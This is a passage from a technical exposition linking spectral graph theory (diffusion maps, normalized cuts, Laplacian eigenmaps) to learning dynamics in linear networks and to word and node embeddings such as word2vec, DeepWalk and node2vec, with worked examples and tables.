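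The diffusion map gives node i the coordinates μₖᵗψₖ(i), where ψₖ is the kth eigenvector of P and k starts at 2 to omit the constant vector. The straight-line distance between two nodes in these coordinates equals their diffusion distance. To see why, scale the eigenvectors so that Σᵤ π(u)ψₖ(u)² = 1. The walk probabilities are then pₜ(i,u) = π(u) Σₖ μₖᵗψₖ(i)ψₖ(u). Substituting this into the definition and using the orthogonality of the eigenvectors (with weights π) removes the cross terms and leaves

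Dₜ(i,j)² = Σₖ μₖ²ᵗ (ψₖ(i) − ψₖ(j))²

The variance along each axis therefore follows the filter μ²ᵗ, and t sets the scale. Coifman and Lafon illustrate this with 900 points in three clusters. After 8 steps, the transition probabilities formed three separate blocks. After 64 steps, the two closest clusters had merged, and after 1,024 steps there was only one block.

Negative values of μ complicate this filter. For the chain of four decades, P has the eigenvalues 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Squaring removes the signs, so the fastest-varying eigenvector gets the largest coordinate for every t. This happens because each step takes the walker from an odd-numbered decade to an even-numbered one or back, so walkers that start at adjacent decades can never be at the same place at the same time. If the walker stays put half the time, the eigenvalues become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The slowest non-constant eigenvector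 then has 90% of the degree-weighted variance at t = 1 and 99% at t = 2. Coifman and Lafon assume that every point has some affinity with itself, which rules out an eigenvalue of −1.

Von Luxburg describes another scaling, which divides each unit eigenvector of L by √λ. The squared distance between two nodes is then proportional to the average number of steps a walker takes to go from one to the other and back. The corresponding filter, 1/λ, also gives more weight to slow eigenvectors but falls more gradually than a diffusion filter with large t.

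### Spectral clustering

Clustering starts from a different problem but leads to the same equation. To split a graph into groups A and B, we could look for the split that cuts the least total edge weight, cut(A,B). This often separates a single weakly linked node from everything else. Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, therefore minimize the normalized cut

Ncut(A,B) = cut(A,B)/vol(A) + cut(A,B)/vol(B)

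where vol(A) is the sum of the degrees in A. Von Luxburg's tutorial explains that this is the probability that a random walker in A leaves it at the next step, plus the same probability for B.

Finding the best split exactly is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. The standard approximation starts with a vector y that gives every node in A the value 1/vol(A) and every node in B the value −1/vol(B). For this y, yᵀLy/yᵀDy equals Ncut(A,B), and yᵀD1 = 0. Allowing y to take any real values, instead of just two, turns the problem into the eigenmap equation, Ly = λDy. The solution with the smallest non-zero λ approximates the best split.

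The chain of four shows when this works well. If the middle link has weight 0.1, cutting it gives an Ncut of 0.095, close to the eigenvalue of 0.091, and the eigenvector (1, 0.909, −0.909, −1) is almost a two-valued label. If all the links have equal weight, the same cut gives an Ncut of 0.667, but the eigenvalue is only 0.5. The eigenvector (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) then changes gradually, with no natural place to split.

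Shi and Malik segment images by linking nearby pixels of similar brightness, colour or texture. They ignore eigenvectors whose values vary smoothly, because these make many ways of splitting the pixels almost equally good. Eigenvectors of this kind predict arcs and circles for ordered concepts.

*On Spectral Clustering* (Ng, Jordan and Weiss, 2001) presents a method for finding k groups at once. The method takes the k slowest eigenvectors of the symmetric normalized Laplacian and treats each node's k entries as a point. It then scales every point to length one and applies k-means, an algorithm that places each point in the group with the nearest average. If the groups have no links between them, each group becomes a single point, as before, and the k points lie at right angles to one another. The method separated two concentric circles of points, which k-means could not do from the original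 coordinates.

Ng and colleagues also advise against interpreting single eigenvectors, because a small change in the data can rotate eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues within the subspace they span. The subspace itself is more stable. Von Luxburg justifies spectral clustering using the Davis–Kahan theorem, which says that the subspace changes by at most the size of the perturbation divided by the gap to the next eigenvalue.

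The approximate split is not guaranteed to be close to the best one. Von Luxburg gives the example of Guattery and Miller's "cockroach" graph, a ladder with some of its rungs missing. The best balanced cut goes across the ladder and removes two links. Clustering with the Fiedler vector of L instead cuts lengthwise through all the remaining rungs, however many there are.

### Early maps of words

Belkin and Niyogi applied eigenmaps to the 300 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, which contains about a million words of English text. They described each word by how often each of the 300 words came directly before or after it, and linked words with similar counts. Infinitives, prepositions and auxiliary verbs formed separate clusters. They did not claim that the words lie on a natural low-dimensional surface.

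Belkin and Goldsmith (2002), in *Using eigenvectors of the bigram graph to infer morpheme identity*, studied this kind of graph in more detail. They built two graphs, one from counts of the words directly to the left of each word and one from counts of the words directly to the right. In each graph, they linked each of the 1,000 most frequent words to the 20 words with the most similar counts, measured by the cosine between the count vectors. A link therefore means that two words occur in similar contexts, even if they never occur together. They used the non-trivial eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, rescaled by node degree.

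In the left-neighbour map of English, one corner contained mostly non-finite verbs ("be", "make"), another finite verbs ("was", "had") and a third mostly nouns. The right-neighbour map had corners for adjectives, for prepositions, and for words that often precede "of" or "to". For French, Belkin and Goldsmith plotted the slowest non-trivial eigenvector of one graph against that of the other, and the nouns fell into separate stripes for feminine singular, masculine singular and plural.

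Belkin and Goldsmith then asked whether a suffix has the same grammatical role wherever it appears, since English "-s", for example, marks both plural nouns and third-person verbs. An automatic analyser had grouped word stems by the set of suffixes they take. They replaced each less frequent word with a label combining its stem's group and its suffix, so "jumped" shared a label with other "-ed" words whose stems take the same endings. If a suffix has a single role, its labels should lie close together on the map. The table gives the average distance of each suffix's labels from their centre, with each axis scaled from 0 to 1.

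| Suffix | Left-neighbour map | Right-neighbour map |
|---|---|---|
| English -ed | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| French -er (infinitive) | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| English -ing | 0.096 | 0.143 |
| English -s | 0.265 | 0.145 |
| French -e | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| English, no suffix | 0.312 | 0.192 |

The suffixes with a single role had the smallest distances. Belkin and Goldsmith suggested a cutoff of 0.10 for the average of the two maps, but they chose it after seeing the results. The evidence is strongest for "-ed", which had 26 labels. Some others that passed, such as "-al" and "-ment", had only two. Belkin and Goldsmith also found that the maps were not precise enough to draw sharp boundaries between grammatical categories.

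The left and right maps differ because the analysts chose different graphs, since the text and the algorithm were the same. Von Luxburg notes that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to this choice and that there is no general rule for choosing a similarity function. No analyst builds the graph for a neural network, which has only its training data and a learning rule, so a theory of its geometry must identify which statistics of the data act as edge weights.

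## Linear networks trained on items that share features

A table of items and their features (a canary can fly, a salmon can swim) is some of the simplest training data a network can have. Items that share many features end up close together inside the network, as if a graph linked them, even though the table contains no links between items. If the network is linear, meaning it only multiplies by weights and adds, we can solve its training equations on paper and calculate its spectral filter at every moment of training.

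### Features that vary smoothly over a graph

The standard model of such a table comes from psychology. In *The discovery of structural form*, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008) asked how a learner could discover that one domain is organized as a tree and another as a chain or a ring. Their program searches for the graph that best explains a table of data. It found a tree for animal species, a chain for Supreme Court judges' votes and separate groups for friendships among prisoners.

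To compare graphs, the program needs to know how probable a feature is on each of them. A feature assigns a value to every node, which gives a vector f. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018) set out the reasoning in the *Supplementary Material* to a later paper. They start with a probability proportional to exp(−½fᵀLf), where fᵀLf is the Dirichlet energy, so a feature is probable if linked items have similar values. But adding the same constant to every value leaves the energy unchanged, so the probabilities cannot add up to one. Replacing L with L + I/σ² solves this by also penalizing large values. The result is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

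(L + I/σ²)⁻¹

This matrix is a function of L, so it has the same eigenvectors. Adding I/σ² raises each eigenvalue from λ to λ + 1/σ², and inverting the sum gives the spectral filter 1/(λ + 1/σ²). Each feature is a random mixture of the Laplacian's eigenvectors, and the coefficients of those with the smallest λ have the largest variance. The filter is steepest when 1/σ² is small. If 1/σ² is much larger than every λ, the filter is nearly flat and the graph has little effect on the features.

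The filter is exact only if every node is an item. In a tree whose items are the leaves, the branching points have no rows in the table, and the covariance of the leaves is one block of the full matrix. The eigenvectors of that block may differ from those of the Laplacian L, but in a balanced tree they still separate the branches.

### Learning one mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyse a linear network that learns which features each item has. The input vector x has a 1 for the current item and a 0 for every other item. A weight matrix W₁ maps x to a hidden layer, and a second matrix W₂ maps the hidden layer to predicted features, so the prediction is W₂W₁x. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices in small steps to reduce the squared error.

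When the steps are small, training depends only on the correlation matrix Σ between features and items, which here is the table itself up to a constant factor. Its singular value decomposition is

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term, called a mode, pairs a pattern v over the items with a pattern u over the features, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. In a table of living things, one mode might separate animals from plants in v and "can move" from "has roots" in u. The item patterns are the eigenvectors of ΣᵀΣ. If the table has many features drawn from the Gaussian model, ΣᵀΣ is proportional to the covariance, so the item patterns are the Laplacian's eigenvectors and s is proportional to 1/√(λ + 1/σ²).

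Suppose the first matrix carries a mode with strength c and the second with strength d. The network then expresses the mode with strength a = cd, and gradient descent gives

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is large when the learning rate is small. If both strengths start small, they stay roughly equal. Setting c = d gives a single equation for each mode:

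τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and growth stops when a reaches s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Saxe and colleagues show that a mode with singular value s takes approximately (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to grow from a small strength ε to within ε of s. The logarithm changes slowly with s, so a mode with twice the singular value takes about half as long. Since s falls as λ rises, the network learns the low-frequency eigenvectors first.

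The order in which the network learns the modes depends on having two layers. With a single weight matrix, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, and every mode approaches its final strength at the same rate. A single matrix can compute anything a two-layer linear network can, but the two-layer network learns differently because how fast each layer changes depends on the strength of the other.

In the hidden layer, item i has the coordinate √a(t) vᵢ for each mode, up to a rotation of the whole layer. The inner products between items therefore weight each mode by the filter a(t), which changes during training. At the end of training, the filter is s, which is proportional to 1/√(λ + 1/σ²), the square root of the covariance's filter. Principal component analysis of the feature table would find the same shape but give its slow directions a larger share of the variance. The network finds the principal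 directions of its data without computing a Laplacian, and these directions match the Laplacian's eigenvectors only if the features vary smoothly over a graph.

### The seven days of the week

For the days of the week, the circle and the two seven-pointed stars have the eigenvalues 0.753, 2.445 and 3.802. With 1/σ² = 0.1, and leaving out the common factor, their singular values are 1.083, 0.627 and 0.506. The network should therefore learn the circle 1.083/0.627 = 1.7 times as fast as the first star. The table shows how all three grow from a starting strength of 0.001.

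| Time, in units of τ | Circle | First star | Second star | Circle's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 84% |
| 6 | 1.08 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 61% |
| End of training | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 49% |

The circle reaches half its final strength at 3.2τ, and the first star does so at 5.1τ. The ratio of these times is 1.6 instead of 1.7 because of the logarithm. The constant mode reaches half strength earlier, at 1.3τ, but centring removes it from the plot.

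The circle is clearest partway through training. By the end, it accounts for only half the variance, although it still fills the first two principal components. Two checkpoints of the same network can therefore have the same eigenvectors but very different filters, so a theory that predicts the size of each component must also specify when in training the prediction applies.

### Rings, clusters, trees and orderings

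Saxe and colleagues checked the S-shaped curves by training a network with 16 hidden units on four items and seven features, and the simulation matched the formula. For their gallery of larger structures, they calculated the singular values and item patterns and inserted them into the solution, so the hidden layers in the gallery are predictions of the theory and do not test it independently.

The ring in the gallery has 20 items, and the 2018 preprint lists its settings as a link weight of 0.7 and 1/σ² = 0.09. With these, the singular value of the slowest-varying sine and cosine is 1.5 times that of the next pair and 4.3 times that of the fastest-varying pattern. The hidden layer therefore separates opposite sides of the ring first and makes finer distinctions later.

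In the cluster example, the items form groups of four, two and three, and each group is linked to its own hidden node. The strongest item patterns identify the groups, and their singular values are about seven times those of the patterns that distinguish members of the same group. The hidden layer therefore has three tight clusters early in training, and the members of each cluster separate much later.

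The gallery has no plot of a grid or a plain chain. Saxe and colleagues argue that sines and cosines describe both approximately, and that the approximation improves as the structure grows and its edges matter less. In the Gaussian model, if every node is an item, the covariance's eigenvectors are exactly cosines for a chain and products of those cosines for a grid. The chain's order appears before its bend, and a square grid's rows and columns appear before its saddle.

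The gallery has a strict ordering instead of a chain. In such an ordering, for example a dominance hierarchy, lower-ranked items have every feature of higher-ranked items, plus at least one more. The inverse of ΣᵀΣ is proportional to the Laplacian of a chain with 1 added to one corner entry, even though this table was not generated from random features on a graph. The extra 1 removes the constant mode, and the strongest item pattern already changes steadily from one end of the order to the other.

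In tree-structured data, each feature starts at the root as +1 or −1 and flips with a small probability along every branch. If the leaves are "dog", "cat", "robin" and "owl", two branches below the root, the paper's flip probability of 0.15 gives a correlation of 0.49 between siblings and 0.24 between a mammal and a bird. The singular value for mammals versus birds is 1.4 times that for dog versus cat, so the network learns the coarse split first.

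Learning the coarse split first can cause temporary mistakes. In the four-item data set, a canary can fly and a salmon cannot. Once the network has separated animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, its output for "can fly" when given a salmon rises towards half the correct value for a canary. The output falls back to zero when the network learns the next mode. A single-layer network never shows this rise and fall. Saxe and colleagues compare the effect to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

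People tend to learn names at an intermediate level ("bird") before "animal" or "robin", but in the tree model the broadest split is always learned first. To explain this, Saxe and colleagues propose that features of different intermediate categories are negatively correlated, which raises the singular values at that level. This amounts to adding negative links to the graph, so the order of learning no longer follows from smoothness over positive links.

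Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, object that Kemp and Tenenbaum's program is given its list of possible forms in advance. The linear network needs no such list, since the same equations apply to every data set in the gallery. But it does not identify the form, so a researcher has to recognize a ring or a tree in its hidden layer.

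### What the result assumes

Small initial weights are essential for the geometry as well as the order of learning. The product W₂W₁ stays the same if we multiply W₁ on the left by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ on the right by the inverse of Q, but the distances between items in the hidden layer can change completely. Starting from small weights leads to the solution with the smallest total squared weight, where Q can only rotate or reflect the layer, which preserves these distances.

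Saxe and colleagues compared networks trained on the four-item data set. Two networks with small initial weights had different individual neurons but nearly identical similarities between items. Two others with large initial weights learned the same predictions, but their similarities differed. A network can therefore solve the task perfectly without learning the predicted geometry. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Dominé, Braun and colleagues (2023) solve the learning equations for a broad class of initial weights and find that the choice of weights can radically alter the course of learning.

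The simple solution also assumes uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues find that if similar items already have similar input vectors, learning speeds up or slows down depending on whether those similarities match the distinctions in the features. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives a solution for correlated inputs. In that solution, for a given singular value, the input variance changes a mode's final strength but not its learning rate, so the final filter can differ from the one that set the order of learning. The same paper notes that a hidden layer with too few units learns only the strongest modes. For the days of the week, three units would be enough for the constant mode and the circle but not for either star.

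Adding more layers keeps the item patterns but changes their relative strengths. In the *Supplementary Information*, Saxe and colleagues show that every hidden layer contains all the distinctions, with strengths that depend on the layer's depth. In a network with M weight matrices of equal strength, a mode with strength a across the whole network has strength a^(m/M) after the first m matrices. With five matrices, the circle of weekdays would hold 39% of the variance in the first hidden layer and 58% in the last.

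Noise is a further limit, because real tables have finitely many features. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of Kₒ items and K_f features hidden in a table of Nₒ items and N_f features. A feature occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The network learns nothing of the category unless

[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

If the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features just passes in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, but a category of 30 items and 30 features does not. A weak community in a concept-similarity graph may therefore not appear in the hidden layer, even if the full covariance would predict that it does.

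Squared error and linearity are the assumptions that differ most from practice. Word embeddings have their own closed-form training dynamics, and this solution does not apply to transformers that memorize graph edges, because they train with cross-entropy. A linear network also cannot represent features that depend on context or on combinations of inputs.

The evidence from nonlinear networks is encouraging but less exact. An earlier nonlinear network by Rogers and McClelland first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. Saxe and colleagues show that its trajectory resembles the linear solution, but they compare two plots without measuring the fit. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prieto and colleagues in which nonlinear autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) arranged the months in a circle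 by approximately performing PCA. They also cite several studies in which language models learn simple correlations between words before more complex ones. These findings support the predicted order of learning, but they do not show that nonlinear networks have the filter 1/√(λ + 1/σ²).

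## Word and node embeddings learned from random walks

Word embedding algorithms learn from running text instead of a table of features. The best known is word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It learns only from which words occur near each other, so the co-occurrence counts act as the edge weights of a graph. The same algorithm can embed the nodes of an actual graph if random walks over the graph replace the text. Then we can calculate much of the spectral filter exactly.

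### Skip-gram with negative sampling

The usual training method for word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre of attention and one for when it is the context of another word. Training repeats four steps:

1. Move a window along the text, and pair the word in the middle with each of the words up to L places before or after it. These are the true pairs.
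2. For each true pair, draw k words at random according to their overall frequency, and pair each of them with the middle word. These are the random pairs, or negative samples.
3. For each pair, take the dot product x of the middle word's vector and the other word's context vector. The model's probability that the pair is a true one is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
4. Adjust the vectors slightly to raise this probability for the true pair and lower it for the random ones.

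Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which dot products this training favours. Suppose the text yields |D| true pairs, of which #(w,c) join word w to context c, #(w) contain w as the middle word and #(c) contain c as the context. The random pairs then join w to c about k#(w)#(c)/|D| times. If the vectors have enough dimensions, every dot product can vary independently, and the best x for this pair maximizes

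#(w,c) log σ(x) + k (#(w)#(c)/|D|) log σ(−x)

At the maximum, σ(x)/σ(−x) equals #(w,c)|D| / (k#(w)#(c)). The left side is e^x, so

x = log [#(w,c)|D| / (#(w)#(c))] − log k = PMI(w,c) − log k

Two words that occur together four times as often as chance would predict have a PMI of log 4, or 1.39. With k = 5, their dot product is −0.22, so two words can have a negative dot product even when they occur together more often than chance.

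In practice, the vectors have a few hundred dimensions and the vocabulary has many thousands of words, so most dot products don't equal their targets. Training gives errors on frequent pairs more weight than errors on rare ones, whereas ordinary matrix factorization weights all pairs equally. Levy and Goldberg compared the two methods on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, using 1,000 dimensions and k = 5. The trained vectors came within 7.1% of the best possible value of the objective. Vectors from the singular value decomposition of the shifted PMI matrix, with its negative entries set to zero, were 94.9% away from it. The PMI formula alone therefore does not determine which eigenvectors a small embedding keeps.

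### From sentences to walks

Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014) applied this kind of model to graphs in *DeepWalk* by treating short random walks as sentences. On a ring of months, a walk might be "March, April, March, February". Their preferred settings were 80 walks of length 40 from every node and a window of 10.

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, derived the matrix that DeepWalk factorizes when it uses negative sampling and the walks are long:

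log [ (vol(G)/(bT)) (P + P² + … + Pᵀ) D⁻¹ ]

The superscript on the last P is the window size T, not a transpose. The volume vol(G) is the sum of all degrees, and b is the number of random pairs per true pair, which Levy and Goldberg call k. Entry (i,j) of Pʳ is the probability of going from node i to node j in r steps, and multiplying by D⁻¹ divides column j by the degree dⱼ. The logarithm applies to each entry separately.

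The formula follows from the PMI result. A long walk is at node i for a fraction dᵢ/vol(G) of its steps, and r steps after a visit to i it is at node j with probability (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ. Multiplying these and averaging over r from 1 to T gives the frequency of the pair in the window. Dividing by the frequency expected by chance, dᵢdⱼ/vol(G)², cancels dᵢ and leaves the expression inside the logarithm, apart from b. Counting pairs backwards along the walk gives the same result, because a walk on an undirected graph goes from i to j in r steps as often as from j to i.

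### The filter before the logarithm

Since r steps of a walk have the filter μʳ, the average over the window has the filter

(1/T)(μ + μ² + … + μᵀ)

where T is again the window size. Qiu and colleagues note that this filter favours large positive μ, and does so more strongly as the window grows.

On a ring of ten nodes, the two eigenvectors that complete one cycle around the ring (the first harmonic) have μ = cos 36° = 0.809, and the two that complete two cycles (the second harmonic) have μ = cos 72° = 0.309. The theorem excludes rings with an even number of nodes, including this one, because a walker on them alternates between odd and even positions, but the formula still gives the expected counts if the starting nodes are evenly spread.

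| Window size | Filter for the first harmonic | Filter for the second harmonic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.089 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.373 | 0.045 | 8.3 |

A wider window makes the circle more dominant, but the ratio approaches a limit of 9.5 because the window always includes short walks, which preserve some of the finer detail. In a diffusion map, the ratio grows without limit as the walks get longer.

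Eigenvectors with negative μ have negative filter values. With a window of 5, the vector that alternates between 1 and −1 around the ring has a filter value of −0.2, which is larger in absolute value than the second harmonic's 0.089. Because every node has two vectors, the model can represent a negative value by giving the context vectors the opposite sign. The filter value therefore falls as λ increases over the slow half of the spectrum, but its absolute value does not keep falling over the whole spectrum.

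### What the logarithm changes

Taking the logarithm of each entry of the matrix generally changes its eigenvectors, unlike taking the logarithm of its eigenvalues. A ring is an exception. Each entry of its matrix depends only on the distance between two nodes round the ring, and so does the entry's logarithm. Both matrices are therefore circulant, with the ring's sines and cosines as eigenvectors. Subtracting log b from every entry affects only the constant eigenvector, which centring removes.

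The filter does change, however. For the ring of ten with a window of 5 and b = 1, the eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvector | Before the logarithm | After the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First harmonic | 5.54 | 7.76 |
| Second harmonic | 0.89 | −1.34 |
| Third harmonic | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Fourth harmonic | −1.20 | 0.09 |
| Alternating vector | −2.00 | −2.10 |

Before the logarithm, neighbouring nodes have an entry of 2.375 and opposite nodes have 0.125, where 1 is the chance level. The logarithms are 0.87 and −2.08, so distant pairs deviate from chance more than close ones. This strengthens the circle, whose share of the variance rises from 61% to 75% if the node and context vectors split each eigenvalue equally.

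If the window is too short to connect some pairs of nodes, their entries are zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Qiu and colleagues avoid this in their method, NetMF, by raising every entry below 1 to 1 before taking logarithms and factorizing the matrix directly. On the ring of ten, raising the entries removes the information about which nodes are far apart, and the ratio of the first two harmonics drops to 1.8. Yet NetMF predicted the interests of bloggers in a social network better than DeepWalk did. It scored 38.4% against DeepWalk's 29.3% when a tenth of the bloggers had labels. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an embedding has a steep filter.

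On irregular graphs, the eigenvectors also change. For the chain of four decades, the slowest non-constant eigenvector of P is (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1). With a window of 3, the corresponding eigenvector of the DeepWalk matrix before the logarithm is (1, 0.71, −0.71, −1), because dividing by unequal degrees mixes the eigenvectors of P. After the logarithm, it is (1, 0.65, −0.65, −1). The decades stay in the same order through both steps, but their spacing changes.

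*InfiniteWalk* (Chanpuriya and Musco, 2020) shows that as the window size T grows, the matrix entries approach the chance level, where log(1 + ε) is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm has less and less effect. Multiplied by T, the matrix approaches the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian plus a diagonal matrix and a few simple correction terms. (The pseudoinverse has the filter 1/λ, except that it maps the constant vector to zero.) Embeddings made directly from this limit predicted node labels poorly. When Chanpuriya and Musco applied log(1 + x/T) to each entry x of the limit, the embeddings became competitive with DeepWalk. Even thresholding each entry of the pseudoinverse to 0 or 1 often worked about as well. They conclude that the entrywise nonlinearity is the main difference between DeepWalk and classical spectral embedding, and that the window size matters largely because it sets the strength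 of that nonlinearity.

### Text as a walk through a semantic space

The logarithm makes more sense if concepts have positions in a space. In *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes*, Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2015) treat co-occurrence counts as the product of a random walk through a semantic space, an idea they take from psychology. Words are points in this space, and the distances between them reflect differences in meaning. They interpret existing embedding algorithms as ways of recovering those distances from the counts, and extend the argument to graphs and manifolds.

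For example, suppose that words i and j have positions xᵢ and xⱼ and occur together with frequency proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2s²). The logarithm is −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2s² plus a constant. Expanding the square gives xᵢ·xⱼ/s² and terms that each depend on only one word, which centring removes. The embedding then reproduces the original positions, up to rotation and scale. Evenly spaced decades would form a straight line rather than a horseshoe, because the logarithm undoes the levelling-off of similarity that causes the bend.

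The result depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. If it falls by a constant factor ρ per step, as it roughly does for years, its logarithm is −|i − j| log(1/ρ). After centring, this matrix equals 2 log(1/ρ) times the pseudoinverse of the chain's Laplacian. Its eigenvectors are therefore the chain's cosines, which only approximate the eigenvectors of the matrix ρ^|i−j| itself. The filter is 1/λ, so for a chain of four decades the first axis accounts for 68% of the variance and the U for 20%. Whether a chain bends in a word embedding therefore depends on the statistics of the text as well as the order of the concepts.

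### Biased walks in node2vec

Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, changed the walks. In their method, each step depends on the previous node as well as the current one. If the walker has just moved from t to v, it chooses among the neighbours of v using these weights, multiplied by the edge weights:

- 1/p for going back to t, so a high return parameter p discourages backtracking.
- 1 for moving to a node that is also linked to t.
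- 1/q for moving to a node two steps from t, so a low in-out parameter q encourages the walker to travel outward.

Setting p = q = 1 gives the ordinary walk. On a ring of ten nodes, a walker can only go back or continue, and it continues with probability p/(p + q), which is 80% when p = 4 and q = 1. By symmetry, the matrix remains circulant and keeps its eigenvectors. With a window of 5, however, these settings lower the first harmonic's filter value before the logarithm from 0.554 to 0.191, because the walker often reaches the far side of the ring within the window.

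Powers of P no longer describe a biased walk on an irregular graph. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for each entry of the node2vec matrix, but it contains the probabilities of a walk with memory and does not reduce to a filter on the Laplacian. Their analysis also assumes negative sampling, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues study a two-layer variant of node2vec with a cross-entropy loss.

Grover and Leskovec argue that the bias can change what the embedding represents, but their evidence is two coloured diagrams of one small network. The network has 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, with links between those who appear together. They embedded the characters and clustered the vectors. With p = 1 and q = 0.5, the clusters were groups of characters from the same subplot, as slow eigenvectors would predict. With q = 2, one cluster contained characters who connect different subplots, and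 another contained mostly minor characters at the edge of the network. Such characters need not be linked to one another, so smoothness over the graph does not explain these clusters.

### Finding communities

Grover and Leskovec also compared node2vec with the eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over all labels. On the blogger network, with half of the nodes labelled, node2vec scored 0.258, DeepWalk 0.211 and the eigenvectors 0.041. They tuned p and q for each network using some of the labels. Since DeepWalk also did far better than the eigenvectors, the biased walks cannot account for most of the difference between node2vec and the eigenvectors.

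Kojaku, Radicchi and colleagues (2023), in *Network community detection via neural embeddings*, studied how weak communities can become before an embedding misses them. Their theory applies to ordinary walks with a window wide enough that the logarithm is nearly linear. It gives the same filter as before, with μ = 1 − λ, and the slowest non-constant eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian receives the largest value.

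They tested the theory on random networks with equal-sized communities. The amount of mixing is 0 when all links are within communities and 1 when links ignore the communities altogether. If the average node has d links, the theory predicts that node2vec can detect communities until the mixing reaches

1 − 1/√d

This is 0.55 for 5 links per node and 0.86 for 50. It is also the theoretical limit for any method, and Laplacian eigenmaps should reach it too if d is large.

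In networks of 100,000 nodes with 50 links each, spectral methods detected communities up to the limit. With 5 links each, Laplacian eigenmaps fell far short of it, but node2vec came close to belief propagation, which is theoretically optimal for these networks. The theory treats node2vec and the Laplacian as equivalent, so it cannot explain this difference. Kojaku and colleagues leave the cause open, but one candidate is their linear approximation, which removes the logarithm.

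The advantage did not extend to every kind of network. Kojaku and colleagues also generated networks of 10,000 nodes with unequal degrees and community sizes. Laplacian eigenmaps did best on these except when links were very sparse, although their performance dropped considerably when the researchers cut the number of dimensions from 64 to 16. Some of node2vec's errors came from k-means, which tends to find groups of similar size. Node2vec's results improved significantly when the researchers supplied the centres of the true communities. Node2vec and DeepWalk did best on four of six real networks: political blogs, airports, scientific citations and political books.

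### Which eigenvectors word2vec learns, and when

For text, the remaining question is which part of the PMI matrix a small embedding learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer it for a close approximation of word2vec. They give each word a single vector and replace the loss for each pair with a parabola that matches it near x = 0. They also weight the pairs so that all the parabolas are equally steep. Up to a constant, the total loss is then proportional to the squared difference between the matrix of dot products and a target matrix M*.

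Let Rᵢⱼ be the observed frequency of a pair divided by the frequency expected by chance, so that PMI = log R. With the simplest choice of weights, the target is

M*ᵢⱼ = 2(Rᵢⱼ − 1)/(Rᵢⱼ + 1)

For R = 2, M* is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. But when two words never occur together, the PMI is minus infinity while M* is only −2, so such pairs cannot dominate the factorization.

If the initial vectors are small, training follows essentially the same dynamics as in the two-layer linear network, so the model learns the eigenvectors of M* one after another, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. A model with d dimensions learns only the top d eigenvectors, and stopping training early similarly limits how many it learns. Word2vec's filter therefore has a cutoff that depends on the number of dimensions and the length of training.

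Karkada and colleagues tested the approximation on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional embeddings. The table shows how often each method completed analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen".

| Method | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training with the approximate loss | 65.1% |
| Direct factorization of M* | 66.3% |
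| Direct factorization of PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct factorization of PMI | 8.4% |

The principal components also closely matched those of word2vec. The first three corresponded to biography, government and geography, while components around the hundredth had no clear meaning. For analogies, the difference between paired words, such as "man" minus "woman", was concentrated in a few of the top eigenvectors. Including more eigenvectors at first strengthened the direction that the pairs share, but further ones added mostly noise. This fits the earlier argument that good parallelograms need a filter that suppresses fine detail.

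To relate M* to a Laplacian, treat the frequency of each pair as an edge weight. The degree of a word is then its overall frequency, and R − 1 is the matrix

D^(−1/2) (I − 𝓛 − vvᵀ) D^(−1/2)

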